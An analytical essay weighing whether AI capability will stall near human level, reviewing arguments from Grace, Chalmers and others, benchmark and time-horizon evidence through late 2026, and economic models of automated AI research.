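Some people expect AI to pass through human level so quickly that hardly anyone will notice. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, draws intelligence as a line on which a village idiot and Einstein are almost at the same point, with the chimpanzee and the mouse some way behind. MIRI claims that an AGI capable of science and engineering is likely to vastly outperform people as soon as it is built or very soon after.

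One argument that AI will pass quickly through the human range is that all human brains have nearly the same design. If tiny differences separate the slowest person from the cleverest, tiny improvements should take a machine from one to the other. Grace (2015) rejects this argument in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, using the analogy of a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, though some do hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. The slow ones have faults, such as a broken fuel tank, that a mechanic could fix in an afternoon. Someone who has built their first car, and finds that it crawls at the same speed, can't conclude that it will be equally easy to make fast, because a broken rocket car already contains nearly all the design work of a fast one.

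Human brains may vary for a similar reason. Each generation has new harmful mutations, and natural selection removes them only gradually, so people would differ in intelligence even if a better brain were very hard to design. As an extreme example, Grace points out that a dead brain closely resembles a living one, yet AI passed the level of dead humans long ago without then quickly surpassing living ones.

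In the comments, a reader suggested that computers might quickly become better examples of the same design. Grace replied that the most advanced AI is by definition the best anyone has designed, and that it would be strange for developers to have an excellent design but only broken copies of it. Her reply is less convincing now than in 2015, because developers have since improved neural networks a great deal by scaling them up, with few changes to the design. Scaling does take far more than an afternoon's work, though.

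Some direct evidence suggests that the range of human ability is wide. AI Impacts cites a 1957 study by William Shockley in which the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and at least one scored 100. But a reader in the online debate *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* cites 1935 work by the psychologist David Wechsler, who compared the best and worst of every 1,000 people on abilities with an absolute scale, including running, and found that the best were often only two or three times better.

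Both findings could be right, because small advantages multiply. A scientist who is 1.5 times better than a colleague at each of six things a good paper requires might produce 11 times as many good papers.

The answer also depends on the unit of measurement. Another reader in the debate found an old study of how many attempts it took to learn to pick the odd object out of a group. Monkeys needed 1,470 and chimpanzees 1,310, while children aged four to six needed 760 and the best people 138. The children needed 710 fewer attempts than the monkeys, and the best people needed 622 fewer than the children, so the first gap is slightly larger. As a ratio, the second gap is much larger, because the children learned about twice as fast as the monkeys and the best people more than five times as fast as the children. The study also mixes ability with age and experience. The post that opened the debate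 offered a worse argument for a wide range of human ability, which was that most people could never have discovered general relativity. As one reader objected, this is true by construction, since the example comes from the very top of human achievement.

Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, also thinks the range is wide, and he doubts that AI will surpass us by as much as we surpass chimpanzees. He attributes our advantage over them to symbolic language and to technology that accumulates over generations. The step from having none of these to having some can happen only once. This is a reason to expect a less dramatic rise above human level, but not to expect the rise to stop.

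Neither side of this debate stresses that the wider the range of human ability is, the more likely a limit unrelated to people is to fall inside it by chance. If chess programs had stopped at a random rating between 800 and 3558, there would have been about a 75 percent chance of their stopping within the human range, which ends at 2882. But the range from an average club player to a professional, roughly 1500 to 2200, covers only about a quarter of the distance from 800 to 3558. A stall somewhere between a beginner and a genius would therefore not be a great coincidence, though a stall at the level of a typical skilled person would be a larger one.

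### Whether builders slow down near their own level

The best objection to the view that human level is arbitrary is that humans are building the machines. A commenter on LessWrong argued that if Martians built AI, their progress might slow as their machines approached Martian level, even though that level meant nothing to anyone else. Human progress might slow near human level for the same reason. The commenter gave a probability of under 20 percent that the best AI would stay at roughly human level for 50 years or more, but considered this much more likely than a stall at any other level.

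Builders could plausibly slow down for several reasons, though the comment doesn't give any. They improve a system by finding its mistakes, and they will find fewer as its answers become as good as their own. They also set the tests, so they face the evaluation problem. And they may run out of ideas for how a system could think better than they do.

However, people routinely build things that outperform them. Chess programs overtook their programmers long before they overtook the world champion, and they kept improving. The objection is stronger for work that, unlike chess, builders can test only by their own judgement.

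Thousands of researchers work on AI, with libraries, computers and each other's advice. If their progress did slow near their own level, that would presumably be the level of the whole community, which is well above the abilities of any one member. That level also rises as AI takes over some of their work.

### S-shaped curves

Growth that starts fast and then levels off follows an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid. In the LessWrong discussion of MIRI's post, one reader expected AI to follow a series of these curves, each levelling off before another method took over. Another asked why the curve that first reached AGI should level off near human level when a machine's limits are so different from a brain's.

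One possible reason for a stall at human level, raised in the discussion, is that some problems may become very hard at the same point for people and for the first AGIs. But there were also two reasons to expect a higher ceiling. People can already see how to make many valuable technologies and mainly lack enough skilled workers to develop them, so the problems ahead may not be so hard. Developers also aim directly at intelligence, whereas evolution produced it as a by-product. The reader who expected the curves said he had meant only temporary plateaus and had little idea where the final limits lay.

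Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* accepts that every exponential trend eventually bends but argues that people tend to announce the bend too early. Official forecasters, for example, predicted year after year that solar power's growth was about to level off. In the post's example of a trend that did stop, the airspeed record rose through several generations of engine and then stuck at about 3,500 kilometres an hour, because nobody had enough reason to pay for anything faster. That limit had nothing to do with how fast birds can fly, and an engineer could have predicted it from the engines.

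Nobody understands AI progress well enough to calculate its limit in this way. For such cases, Astral Codex Ten recommends Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. If the present trend began seven years ago, in 2019, the chance that it ends within the next n years is n/(7 + n), which is 22 percent for two years and 50 percent for seven.

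The blog uses the rule to argue against people who expect AI to stall, but the result depends on how long AI takes to cross the human range. If the crossing takes two years, the trend will probably outlast it. If it takes ten years, as it did for eye scans, the chance that the trend ends during the crossing is 59 percent. If the trend does end, progress could plateau, slow down, or speed up.

### Chalmers on obstacles

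Chalmers divides the route to superintelligence into three stages, which he calls AI, AI+ and AI++. AI is at least as intelligent as an average person. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and AI++ exceeds that person by at least as much as that person exceeds a mouse. A plateau at human level would mean reaching AI but not AI+.

Chalmers expects the step to AI+ to follow within decades because developers will probably reach human level by an "extendible method", one that they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Software and learning algorithms can almost always be improved. But he says that two methods might not be extendible, ordinary human reproduction and brain emulation, which means simulating a particular brain in detail. A more accurate simulation of a person is still only as intelligent as that person, so emulation does have a ceiling at human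 level. Chalmers thinks that emulated people would soon help to find a method without such a ceiling, since they could run faster or work in large groups. Learning from human writing resembles emulation to the extent that the model only reproduces what people would say.

Chalmers does not find it very plausible that people are as intelligent as anything can be, or that they sit on a local peak, from which every small change makes a mind worse. He argues that minds can vary in so many ways that some path to greater intelligence probably exists, and that a designer, unlike evolution, can jump to a very different design without going through the ones in between. He also sees little reason to believe that we could create minds as intelligent as our own but no more intelligent, though he does not rule it out.

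Chalmers thinks diminishing returns are the most serious of the structural obstacles. In his example, a 10 percent increase in intelligence leads to a 5 percent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. These increases compound to only about 21 percent, so AI that began at human level would level off just above it. But if each increase were nine-tenths of the one before, the ceiling would be about 2.7 times the starting level, and a slightly gentler decline would put it far higher. Diminishing returns therefore produce a plateau near human level only if they are steep and set in at about that point. Chalmers instead expects gains to grow from one generation to the next, an assumption that Thorstad considers poorly supported.

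Two other kinds of obstacle could arise even if intelligence can still increase. First, the abilities that improve might not be the ones people care about. Better programming, for example, might not bring better solutions to social problems. Second, people might choose to stop. Chalmers considers a lack of motivation, or active prevention, the most likely reason that superintelligence would not appear. Fear might well stop development near human level, but that would be a deliberate pause rather than a limit on how capable AI could become. When Chalmers raised the idea with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the American government would not prevent such research, for fear that a foreign power would get there first.

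### Where the burden of proof lies

Stopping at human level in every skill would require many coincidences, because skills develop at different speeds. Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, notes that by the time an AI has matched the last human skill, it will be far ahead in many others, as computers already are in arithmetic. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) goes further and criticises placing human and machine intelligence on a single line. If there is no such line, there is no single point where progress could stop, and a plateau at human level would have to mean that the weakest of the necessary skills had stopped improving at about our level, whatever happened to the rest.

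Chalmers asks anyone who predicts an intelligence explosion to show that no obstacle will prevent it, and anyone who denies it to say which obstacle will. Predicting only that AI will pass human level requires much less, since slow progress would be enough. Predicting that AI will stop near the level of a typical skilled person requires a mechanism that ties its abilities to human ones, such as training on human work, marking by human judges, or builders who can't make anything more capable than themselves. A general belief that all growth ends doesn't explain why it would end at that level.

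## Whether the record to late 2026 shows a plateau

AI systems were still improving quickly in November 2026, so there had been no plateau, in the sense of years with hardly any gain. Many observers thought one had begun in late 2024 and again in August 2025, and both times the best models were much better a year later. But the evidence for continued progress comes mostly from tests that a computer can mark. Progress in everyday research work is harder to measure, and some evidence suggests it has been slower.

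### Orion and GPT-5

*Is AI's meteoric rise beginning to slow?* (Chapman and Pigman, 2024), a November 2024 report from the news agency AFP, described a growing belief in Silicon Valley that progress in large AI models might be slowing. Its most specific evidence was a delay at OpenAI. Sources had told The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI was holding back the successor to GPT-4, known internally as Orion, because it was a smaller improvement than the company had expected. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the industry, said it was "just a fantasy" that language models would become AGI with continued scaling. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted "There is no wall" without elaborating. The case for a plateau thus rested largely on unnamed sources' opinions of one unreleased model, along with the general worry that training text was running out.

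About a month later, OpenAI announced o3, a model that spent longer reasoning before it answered. According to the online post *We are in a new paradigm of AI progress*, the best previous score on FrontierMath, a set of original problems written by expert mathematicians, was about 2 percent, and OpenAI said that o3 scored 25 percent. Epoch AI's director wrote that AI had "hit a wall, and smashed it through". OpenAI's figure may have overstated the model's ability. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, put the leading score at only about 10 percent at the beginning of 2025 and about 25 percent in October.

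Other scores also rose during those months. The best result on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from over 100 fields, went from about 5 percent to about 25 percent. Bengio and colleagues said that the improvements came largely without bigger training runs and concluded that AI was more likely to keep improving than to plateau. The sources who talked about Orion may therefore have been right that a larger model had brought less improvement than OpenAI hoped. But developers had already found another way to use their computing power, so it was a mistake to infer that AI as a whole would stall.

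The second alarm came when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Many people had waited more than two years for a leap as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and some took their disappointment as a sign that progress had stalled. They were comparing GPT-5 with recent models such as o3, released that April, rather than with GPT-4. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that GPT-4 could complete programming tasks that took a person four minutes, and GPT-5 could complete tasks that took three hours. Six months after GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours.

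In April 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called recent progress "surprisingly slow" while arguing that much larger gains were on the way (The Decoder, *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*).

### Epoch's Capabilities Index

A single test can't track AI progress for long because models soon score near its maximum. Epoch AI therefore combines many tests into its Capabilities Index. Models released around the same time usually take several of the same tests, and these overlaps let Epoch put old and new models on one scale even if they share no tests. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch found that the best score on the index rose by about 15 points a year between April 2024 and the end of 2025, almost twice as fast as before. Its later estimate, with data to September 2026, is 14 points a year since September 2024.

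Internal data from two companies suggest a similar or faster pace. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Its best guess was that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*).

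The philosopher Toby Ord objects that one of Anthropic's models, Mythos, came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump. Allowing for that, he reads the scores as showing progress only 1.4 times as fast as before. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump and an otherwise unchanged rate, but thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. They disagree about whether progress has sped up, but neither describes a slowdown.

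A point on the index has no fixed meaning. The online post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes this argument about AI tests in general. One degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the thermometer, but nobody knows whether going from 140 to 150 on the index is as large an improvement in ability as going from 150 to 160. Test scores can show that one model is better than another, but not how much better. Since each leading model has beaten the last, the scores are good evidence against a complete stop, but they are much weaker evidence that ability is growing at a steady rate.

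The apparent pace of progress also depends on which tests are used. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, the subjects best suited to reinforcement learning. Progress did not speed up on another measure, which tests models without external tools, though Epoch had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. Models might have improved much less at work that can't be graded automatically, and the index would hardly show it.

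### Time horizons

METR's time horizon has a more natural unit, human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) defines the 50 percent time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50 percent success rate. The horizon does not measure how long the model works, and models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

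To measure it, METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and records how long they take. It then gives a model six attempts at each task and fits a curve that relates success to task length. The curve can be written as:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^k)

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds at a task, t is the time a person needs to do it, h is the 50 percent horizon (the value of t at which p is 0.5), and k sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The 80 percent horizon is the shorter task length at which p is 0.8.

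By early 2026 METR's tasks were becoming too easy to measure the best models. The hardest took people about 30 hours, according to Lee, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of these, which left METR with little evidence of what the model could not do. The confidence interval for the model's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. A METR researcher told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved an estimate of 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. In May, METR added a warning to its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Longer tasks are expensive to prepare. At METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, timing one person on one 160-hour task costs $8,000, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to do it.

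On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with results from a larger set of tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), relaying an account in The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models could finish was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, task length grows about tenfold in a year.

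| Model | Release | Capabilities Index | Task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 3 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | About a working week |

The index figures come from Epoch AI, and the task lengths from Lee and Faisal. Astra's task length comes from the new set of tasks, so the comparison with earlier models is rough. The index rose about 12 points a year between o1 and GPT-5, and about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and Astra. GPT-5 may therefore have been a slightly small step on this measure, which gives its critics some support, but neither column appears to show progress stopping.

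In early 2026, the LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that the tenfold yearly growth in time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing power. METR's November figure shows no such slowdown, though the forecast also covers 2027.

METR's new tasks also include some that require judgement, and models did much worse on these. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results do not track change over time, so they cannot yet show whether progress on such work has stalled.

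Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that we can learn almost nothing from even the original measure about when AI might replace workers. A program scores every task, no task involves working with other agents, and few tasks carry a severe penalty for a mistake. He also criticises METR for relying on a small and biased sample of people. These faults make it hard to infer from the horizon what AI can do in everyday work. They do less to explain why the horizon keeps growing, because artificial tasks can still show that one model is better than another.

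### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a system copes with something unfamiliar, using small interactive environments, like video games, in which the player has to discover the rules. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), which runs the test, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that the best leading model scored 0.5 percent when the test launched in March 2026. By late July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30 percent.

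On 3 September the foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard software for connecting a model to the test. Every company's models are tested with that software, so this is the score to compare with the earlier ones. Astra scored 99.9 percent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its working memory. The model was the same in both cases, so the 37-point difference came from the software.

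Even the lower score is a large gain in six months on a test that every leading model had failed. A weak result can also reflect poor software around the model. Someone who saw only the 62.7 percent might think that Astra had reached its limit, but the same model could solve almost everything when its memory was managed differently.

### How tests can mislead

When a test becomes too easy, its scores level off, which can look like a plateau in progress. MMLU, a multiple-choice test, is an example. Lee reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020 and GPT-4 had reached 86.4 percent by 2023, but GPT-4o scored only 88.7 percent in 2024 and GPT-4.1 only 90.2 percent in 2025. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score above 93 percent without having seen the answer key. MMLU scores nearly stopped rising after GPT-4, while the length of programming tasks that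 models could complete rose from minutes to hours.

A test's design can also cap scores at human level. A model loses marks when it is right and the human answer key is wrong. If people can already get the maximum score, a model that gets it has shown only that it has caught up. ARC-AGI-3 has this limit, since people solve every environment. METR can add longer tasks to its time-horizon measure, but the measure relies on how long people take to complete each task. An open mathematical problem has no human completion time, so a machine that solves one gets no credit on this scale.

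A rising test score doesn't prove that AI has become more useful. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that by 2018, language models were beating people on a test of reading comprehension but were still useless for most tasks. Usefulness can also stay flat for a time while the success rate rises, because failed attempts take time to check and redo. Suppose a job takes a person three hours, and checking an AI's attempt takes one hour. If the AI succeeds 10 percent of the time, trying it first and redoing the failures takes 3.7 hours on average. If the success rate triples to 30 percent, the average is 3.1 hours, which is still longer than doing the job without AI. At 60 percent, the average falls to 2.2 hours, and the AI looks worth using.

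### Work inside OpenAI and Google

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the strongest recent case for slower progress in real work. Naam compared the tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google with what forecasters would expect from test scores. He derived the expected figures by extrapolation, converting scores on the Capabilities Index into METR time horizons. At 80 percent success, the expected horizon was 33 times longer than the internal horizon at OpenAI and 41 times longer than the one at Google.

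In another of Naam's comparisons, the same kind of conversion put the horizon of the best models at 26.7 hours on 1 September, which was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. They are about four times as large as the ratios in the first comparison, probably because the 26.7 hours describes the best models from any developer, not each company's own. In both comparisons, the longer horizon is an estimate from index scores, and METR did not measure it.

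OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks on their own. Its success rates for two ranges of task length allow a rough check, because they are enough to fit METR's type of curve if a typical task falls in the middle of each range (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours).

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
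| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50 percent horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80 percent horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 80 percent horizon for October is 16 minutes, close to the 12 minutes used in Naam's ratio. It barely grew over seven months, and Naam likewise finds that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew far more slowly than the forecasts predicted. But the same data imply that the 50 percent horizon more than doubled over the same period, with a doubling time of about five months. That is slower than METR's 3.6 months but far from a plateau.

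The two horizons changed so differently because the curve became flatter. In March, agents succeeded on the longer tasks little more than half as often as on the shorter ones, and in October about three-quarters as often. A flatter curve implies that agents can sometimes do very long tasks but still fail at some short ones. However, the 80 percent figure is sensitive to small changes in the data, because it depends on extending the curve to tasks much shorter than any in the table. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 32 percent instead of 35, the implied horizon would have been 28 minutes, not 16.

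Part of the gap between performance on tests and at work comes from how task length is measured. METR times skilled professionals who have never seen the task, and warns that somebody who knew the project would be faster. A job that takes an OpenAI researcher two hours might take one of METR's contractors a day. A model would then have a much longer horizon measured in the contractor's hours than in the researcher's, even if it were equally good at test tasks and real work.

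Some tasks may also be impossible for reasons unrelated to their length, an objection Naam discusses. If 15 percent of tasks were impossible because, for example, their instructions were wrong, an agent would have to complete 94 percent of the rest to reach 80 percent overall. An agent could then improve a great deal and still have a very short 80 percent horizon.

According to iXBT, OpenAI warns that its staff may also have given agents different work as the models got better. If they assigned harder jobs, the success rates understate the improvement, but if they learned which jobs agents were good at, the rates overstate it. Success varies greatly with the kind of work. OpenAI reports 79 percent success at monitoring training runs and only 25 percent at writing code for the systems that run finished models. Writing that code is ordinary software engineering, so the agents' weakness is not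 confined to taste or judgement.

Naam's comparison is good evidence that AI is much less reliable at work than its test scores suggest, and that forecasters should not read a time horizon as a prediction of what work an employee can hand over to AI. It is weaker evidence of a stall, because in seven months agents doubled their success rate on tasks of two to four hours and improved even more on longer ones. But if reliability on short tasks has stopped improving, average success rates could keep rising for some time before anyone could leave the agents unsupervised.

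### The AI100 study

Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which asks a panel of experts to review the field every five years, published a broader assessment on 10 November 2026. *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the 12 panellists credit scaling with the main advances of the past five years but think it is now running short of new, high-quality data. They also say that computing power for the best models costs too much.

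The panel expects a change of method, not the plateau that the headline suggests, with the next phase depending on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. In this report's terms, it predicts trouble for one part of the present recipe and further progress from the others, which is roughly what happened after Orion. The panel also warns that readers will find the study already out of date. A summary in Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* says that the technology "has outrun both expectations and governance".

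The panel's claim about data and computing cost is also hard to test from published scores. Models can improve because developers trained them on more text, taught them to reason better or gave them better software, and a score does not separate these causes.

### What a real plateau would look like

In a real plateau, scores would stay flat at every leading company, on both old and new tests that still had plenty of room for improvement. New tests are especially informative because developers have not yet trained for them. The leading score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5 to 62.7 percent in about six months, whereas in a plateau it would have stayed close to its level at launch.

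A few disappointing months would not be enough to show a plateau. The Capabilities Index has been rising by about 14 points a year, so a gain of only two or three points in a year would be a sharp break from the trend, and a second such year would be good evidence of a plateau. A plateau in time horizons might take as long to detect. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 covered a 13-fold range, which is wider than a year of growth at the recent rate, so METR could not have told from one model whether progress had stopped for a year or continued as usual. METR's longer tasks should make these estimates more precise.

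Public scores could also go flat because companies kept their best models private or deliberately paused development. Companies have unreleased models that are better than the ones they sell, as Zvi stresses. Anyone claiming a plateau would need evidence that developers were still trying to improve their models and failing.

Perplexity in pretraining would probably give the earliest warning of a plateau, because developers can follow it during a training run, long before anybody tests the finished model. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and it can be read as the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. Under the 2022 constants, Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.94 is a perplexity of about 7.0, and the loss of 1.81 for the model ten times larger is about 6.1. According to Zvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI published in November 2026 how its perplexity had improved over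 time and asked other companies to do the same. If perplexity stopped falling despite large increases in data and computing power, scaling up pretraining would have stopped helping. But that alone would not stop progress, since models made large gains in 2025 mostly without bigger training runs.

Tests without a maximum score could show whether the other methods were failing too. In July 2026, METR asked six models to speed up a small language model's training, which volunteers had already made 33 times faster. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while the newer GPT-5.5 cut the time by about 1 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5 percent. A model can keep improving on this task as long as anyone can find a faster way to train, and METR can compare the cost of each gain with what people would charge for it.

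If limits in human teaching and marking caused a plateau, the first signs should appear in work that only people can judge. METR's new tasks are a starting point for recording progress in that work. If models still cannot design a useful test in 2028, while the length of programming task they can complete keeps doubling, AI would have stalled in one kind of work but not the other.

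## Whether human-level AI researchers would end a plateau

An architecture-specific plateau would last until somebody found a better method. Human-level AI could shorten the search, because developers could run many copies of it on the problem. The time saved would depend on how much extra researchers help, how fast the remaining ideas get harder to find, and whether there is enough compute to test them. In a fundamental plateau there would be no better method to find, but human-level AI could still make existing systems cheaper.

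### A model of research growth

Economists often describe technological progress with a formula like this one:

g = k · L^x · A^(−y)

A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much AI work a given amount of compute can do, and g is the rate at which A grows. L is research effort, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent x sets how much progress speeds up when effort increases. Doubling the effort doubles the speed of progress if x is 1, but raises it by only 41 percent if x is 0.5, because researchers duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way. The exponent y sets how fast ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

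If AIs do all the research, L depends on A. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many researchers, so L is proportional to A times the amount of compute. With compute fixed, the formula becomes:

g ∝ A^(x − y)

Progress therefore speeds up if x is larger than y and slows down if x is smaller. Suppose x is 0.5 and y is 0.4. When A doubles, the extra researchers multiply the growth rate by 1.41 and the harder ideas multiply it by 0.76, so growth ends up 7 percent faster. If y is 0.7 instead, the harder ideas multiply it by 0.62, and growth ends up 13 percent slower.

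These small differences add up. The table assumes that the first doubling of efficiency takes six months.

| | x = 0.5, y = 0.4 | x = y | x = 0.5, y = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate after each doubling | 7% higher | Unchanged | 13% lower |
| Time for the tenth doubling | 3.2 months | 6 months | 21 months |
| Time for all ten (a 1,024-fold gain) | 3.7 years | 5 years | 10 years |

Even in the slowest case, software becomes a thousand times more efficient within about a decade. If compute doubled every year, efficiency growth in this slowest case would settle at about 2.5 doublings a year instead of slowing indefinitely.

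AI could help supply that compute by designing better chips and raising the economic output that pays for research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines these effects in a model of several research sectors. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors makes growth infinite within six years. The result depends on the assumed strength of each effect, and real growth can't become infinite, but it shows that a small amount of automation outside software could matter a great deal.

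### What a plateau changes

In the formula, A can stand for how cheap AI is to run or how clever it is. During a plateau, only the cost can improve. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, describes this situation in a toy model. The model's AGIs write research papers that make AGIs cheaper to run, so the same hardware can hold more of them, but no AGI gets better at research. Eth and Davidson chose this assumption for simplicity, but it fits a fundamental plateau well.

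The model starts with one AGI that writes one paper a month. The first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, so it takes two months. In one version, each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last. Two AGIs then take three months to write the next six papers, and four AGIs take four and a half months to write the next 18. Progress slows, which Eth and Davidson call a fizzle. In the other version, each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last. The second doubling takes one and a half months, the third takes just over one, and the number of AGIs becomes infinite after eight months.

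So the number of AIs could explode even if their intelligence never changed. The explosion would eventually stop, because human-level thought must require some minimum amount of computation. It would probably slow down well before then. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) stresses generation time, which is how long it takes for better AI to improve research and for that research to produce better AI again. Growth can approach infinity by a definite date only if generation time rapidly approaches zero. In the toy model's fast version, the eleventh doubling would take about three days, but training a large model can take months. Growth could still be faster than exponential even if generation time didn't rapidly approach zero.

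In an architecture-specific plateau, the same loop would also increase the number of researchers looking for a new method. If AI became ten times cheaper, ten times as many AIs could join the search, though none would be more capable. This assumes that the AIs can do research. Human researchers would still have to supply any necessary abilities the AIs lacked.

Even then, the search might speed up. Eth and Davidson consider a point when AI does 95 percent of AI research tasks. Human researchers could all move to the remaining 5 percent, which would then get 20 times as much human effort. If x were 0.5, meaning that speed grows with the square root of effort, that part of the work would go about 4.5 times faster.

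### Ideas getting harder to find

The best-known evidence that research gets harder comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. They found that sustaining Moore's law took about 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. If AI research followed the same pattern, a fixed number of AI researchers would make slower and slower progress.

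Genewein and colleagues reply that developers could quickly increase the number of artificial researchers 18-fold. They estimate that effective compute is growing tenfold a year. If that continues, the increase would take about 15 months, compared with four decades in the chip industry.

Bloom's figure is also less discouraging than it looks. Over those four decades, transistor counts doubled about 20 times while research effort doubled about four times, so each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of transistor counts. Eth and Davidson call this ratio r. In the formula above, r is x divided by y, so progress speeds up when r is above 1. In the two worked cases, r is 1.25 and 0.71. r can be well above 1 even when ideas are getting much harder to find.

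For software, Eth and Davidson rely mostly on estimates by Epoch AI, which compare gains in efficiency with growth in the number of researchers.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method for allocating resources) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

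Image recognition is the most relevant field, since it uses the same kind of neural networks as language models, but its r could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.4. The estimate for algorithms in general is Eth and Davidson's own, and they advise treating it with especially great caution. Most of the other fields have little to do with modern AI.

Eth and Davidson then adjust r upwards. They think it could be up to twice as high because developers can combine better training with other improvements, such as better software around the model. It could double again because efficiency figures don't fully capture gains in AI capabilities. Their best guess is that r is between about 1 and 4.

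The second adjustment would not apply during a plateau, because AI would not be getting more capable. If leaving it out halved the whole range, r would lie between about 0.5 and 2, and the loop could either speed up or slow down. This case for an explosion is therefore weaker if AI has stalled than if it is still improving.

A fizzle could still bring fast progress at first. In their example, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. Each doubling then takes 35 percent longer than the last, but efficiency still rises about 30-fold in the first year. (Growth falls faster here than in the worked case with a similar r because Eth and Davidson's calculation ignores duplicated work.)

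They also give a reason to expect that better methods exist. By their rough estimate, a human brain performs about 10^24 operations between birth and productive adulthood, while developers used close to 10^26 to train the largest models of early 2025. A machine that learned as efficiently as a person would need about a hundredth of the compute. The brain estimate could be wrong by a large factor, but it suggests that if one architecture reached a plateau, there would still be plenty of room for better ones.

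### Experiments need compute

Researchers also have to test their ideas, and most tests in AI use a lot of compute. All the estimates of r come from periods when compute was growing fast, and Eth and Davidson acknowledge that many of the gains might have come from this growth rather than from the researchers. If so, a million AI researchers with no additional chips would spend most of their time waiting for compute to run their tests.

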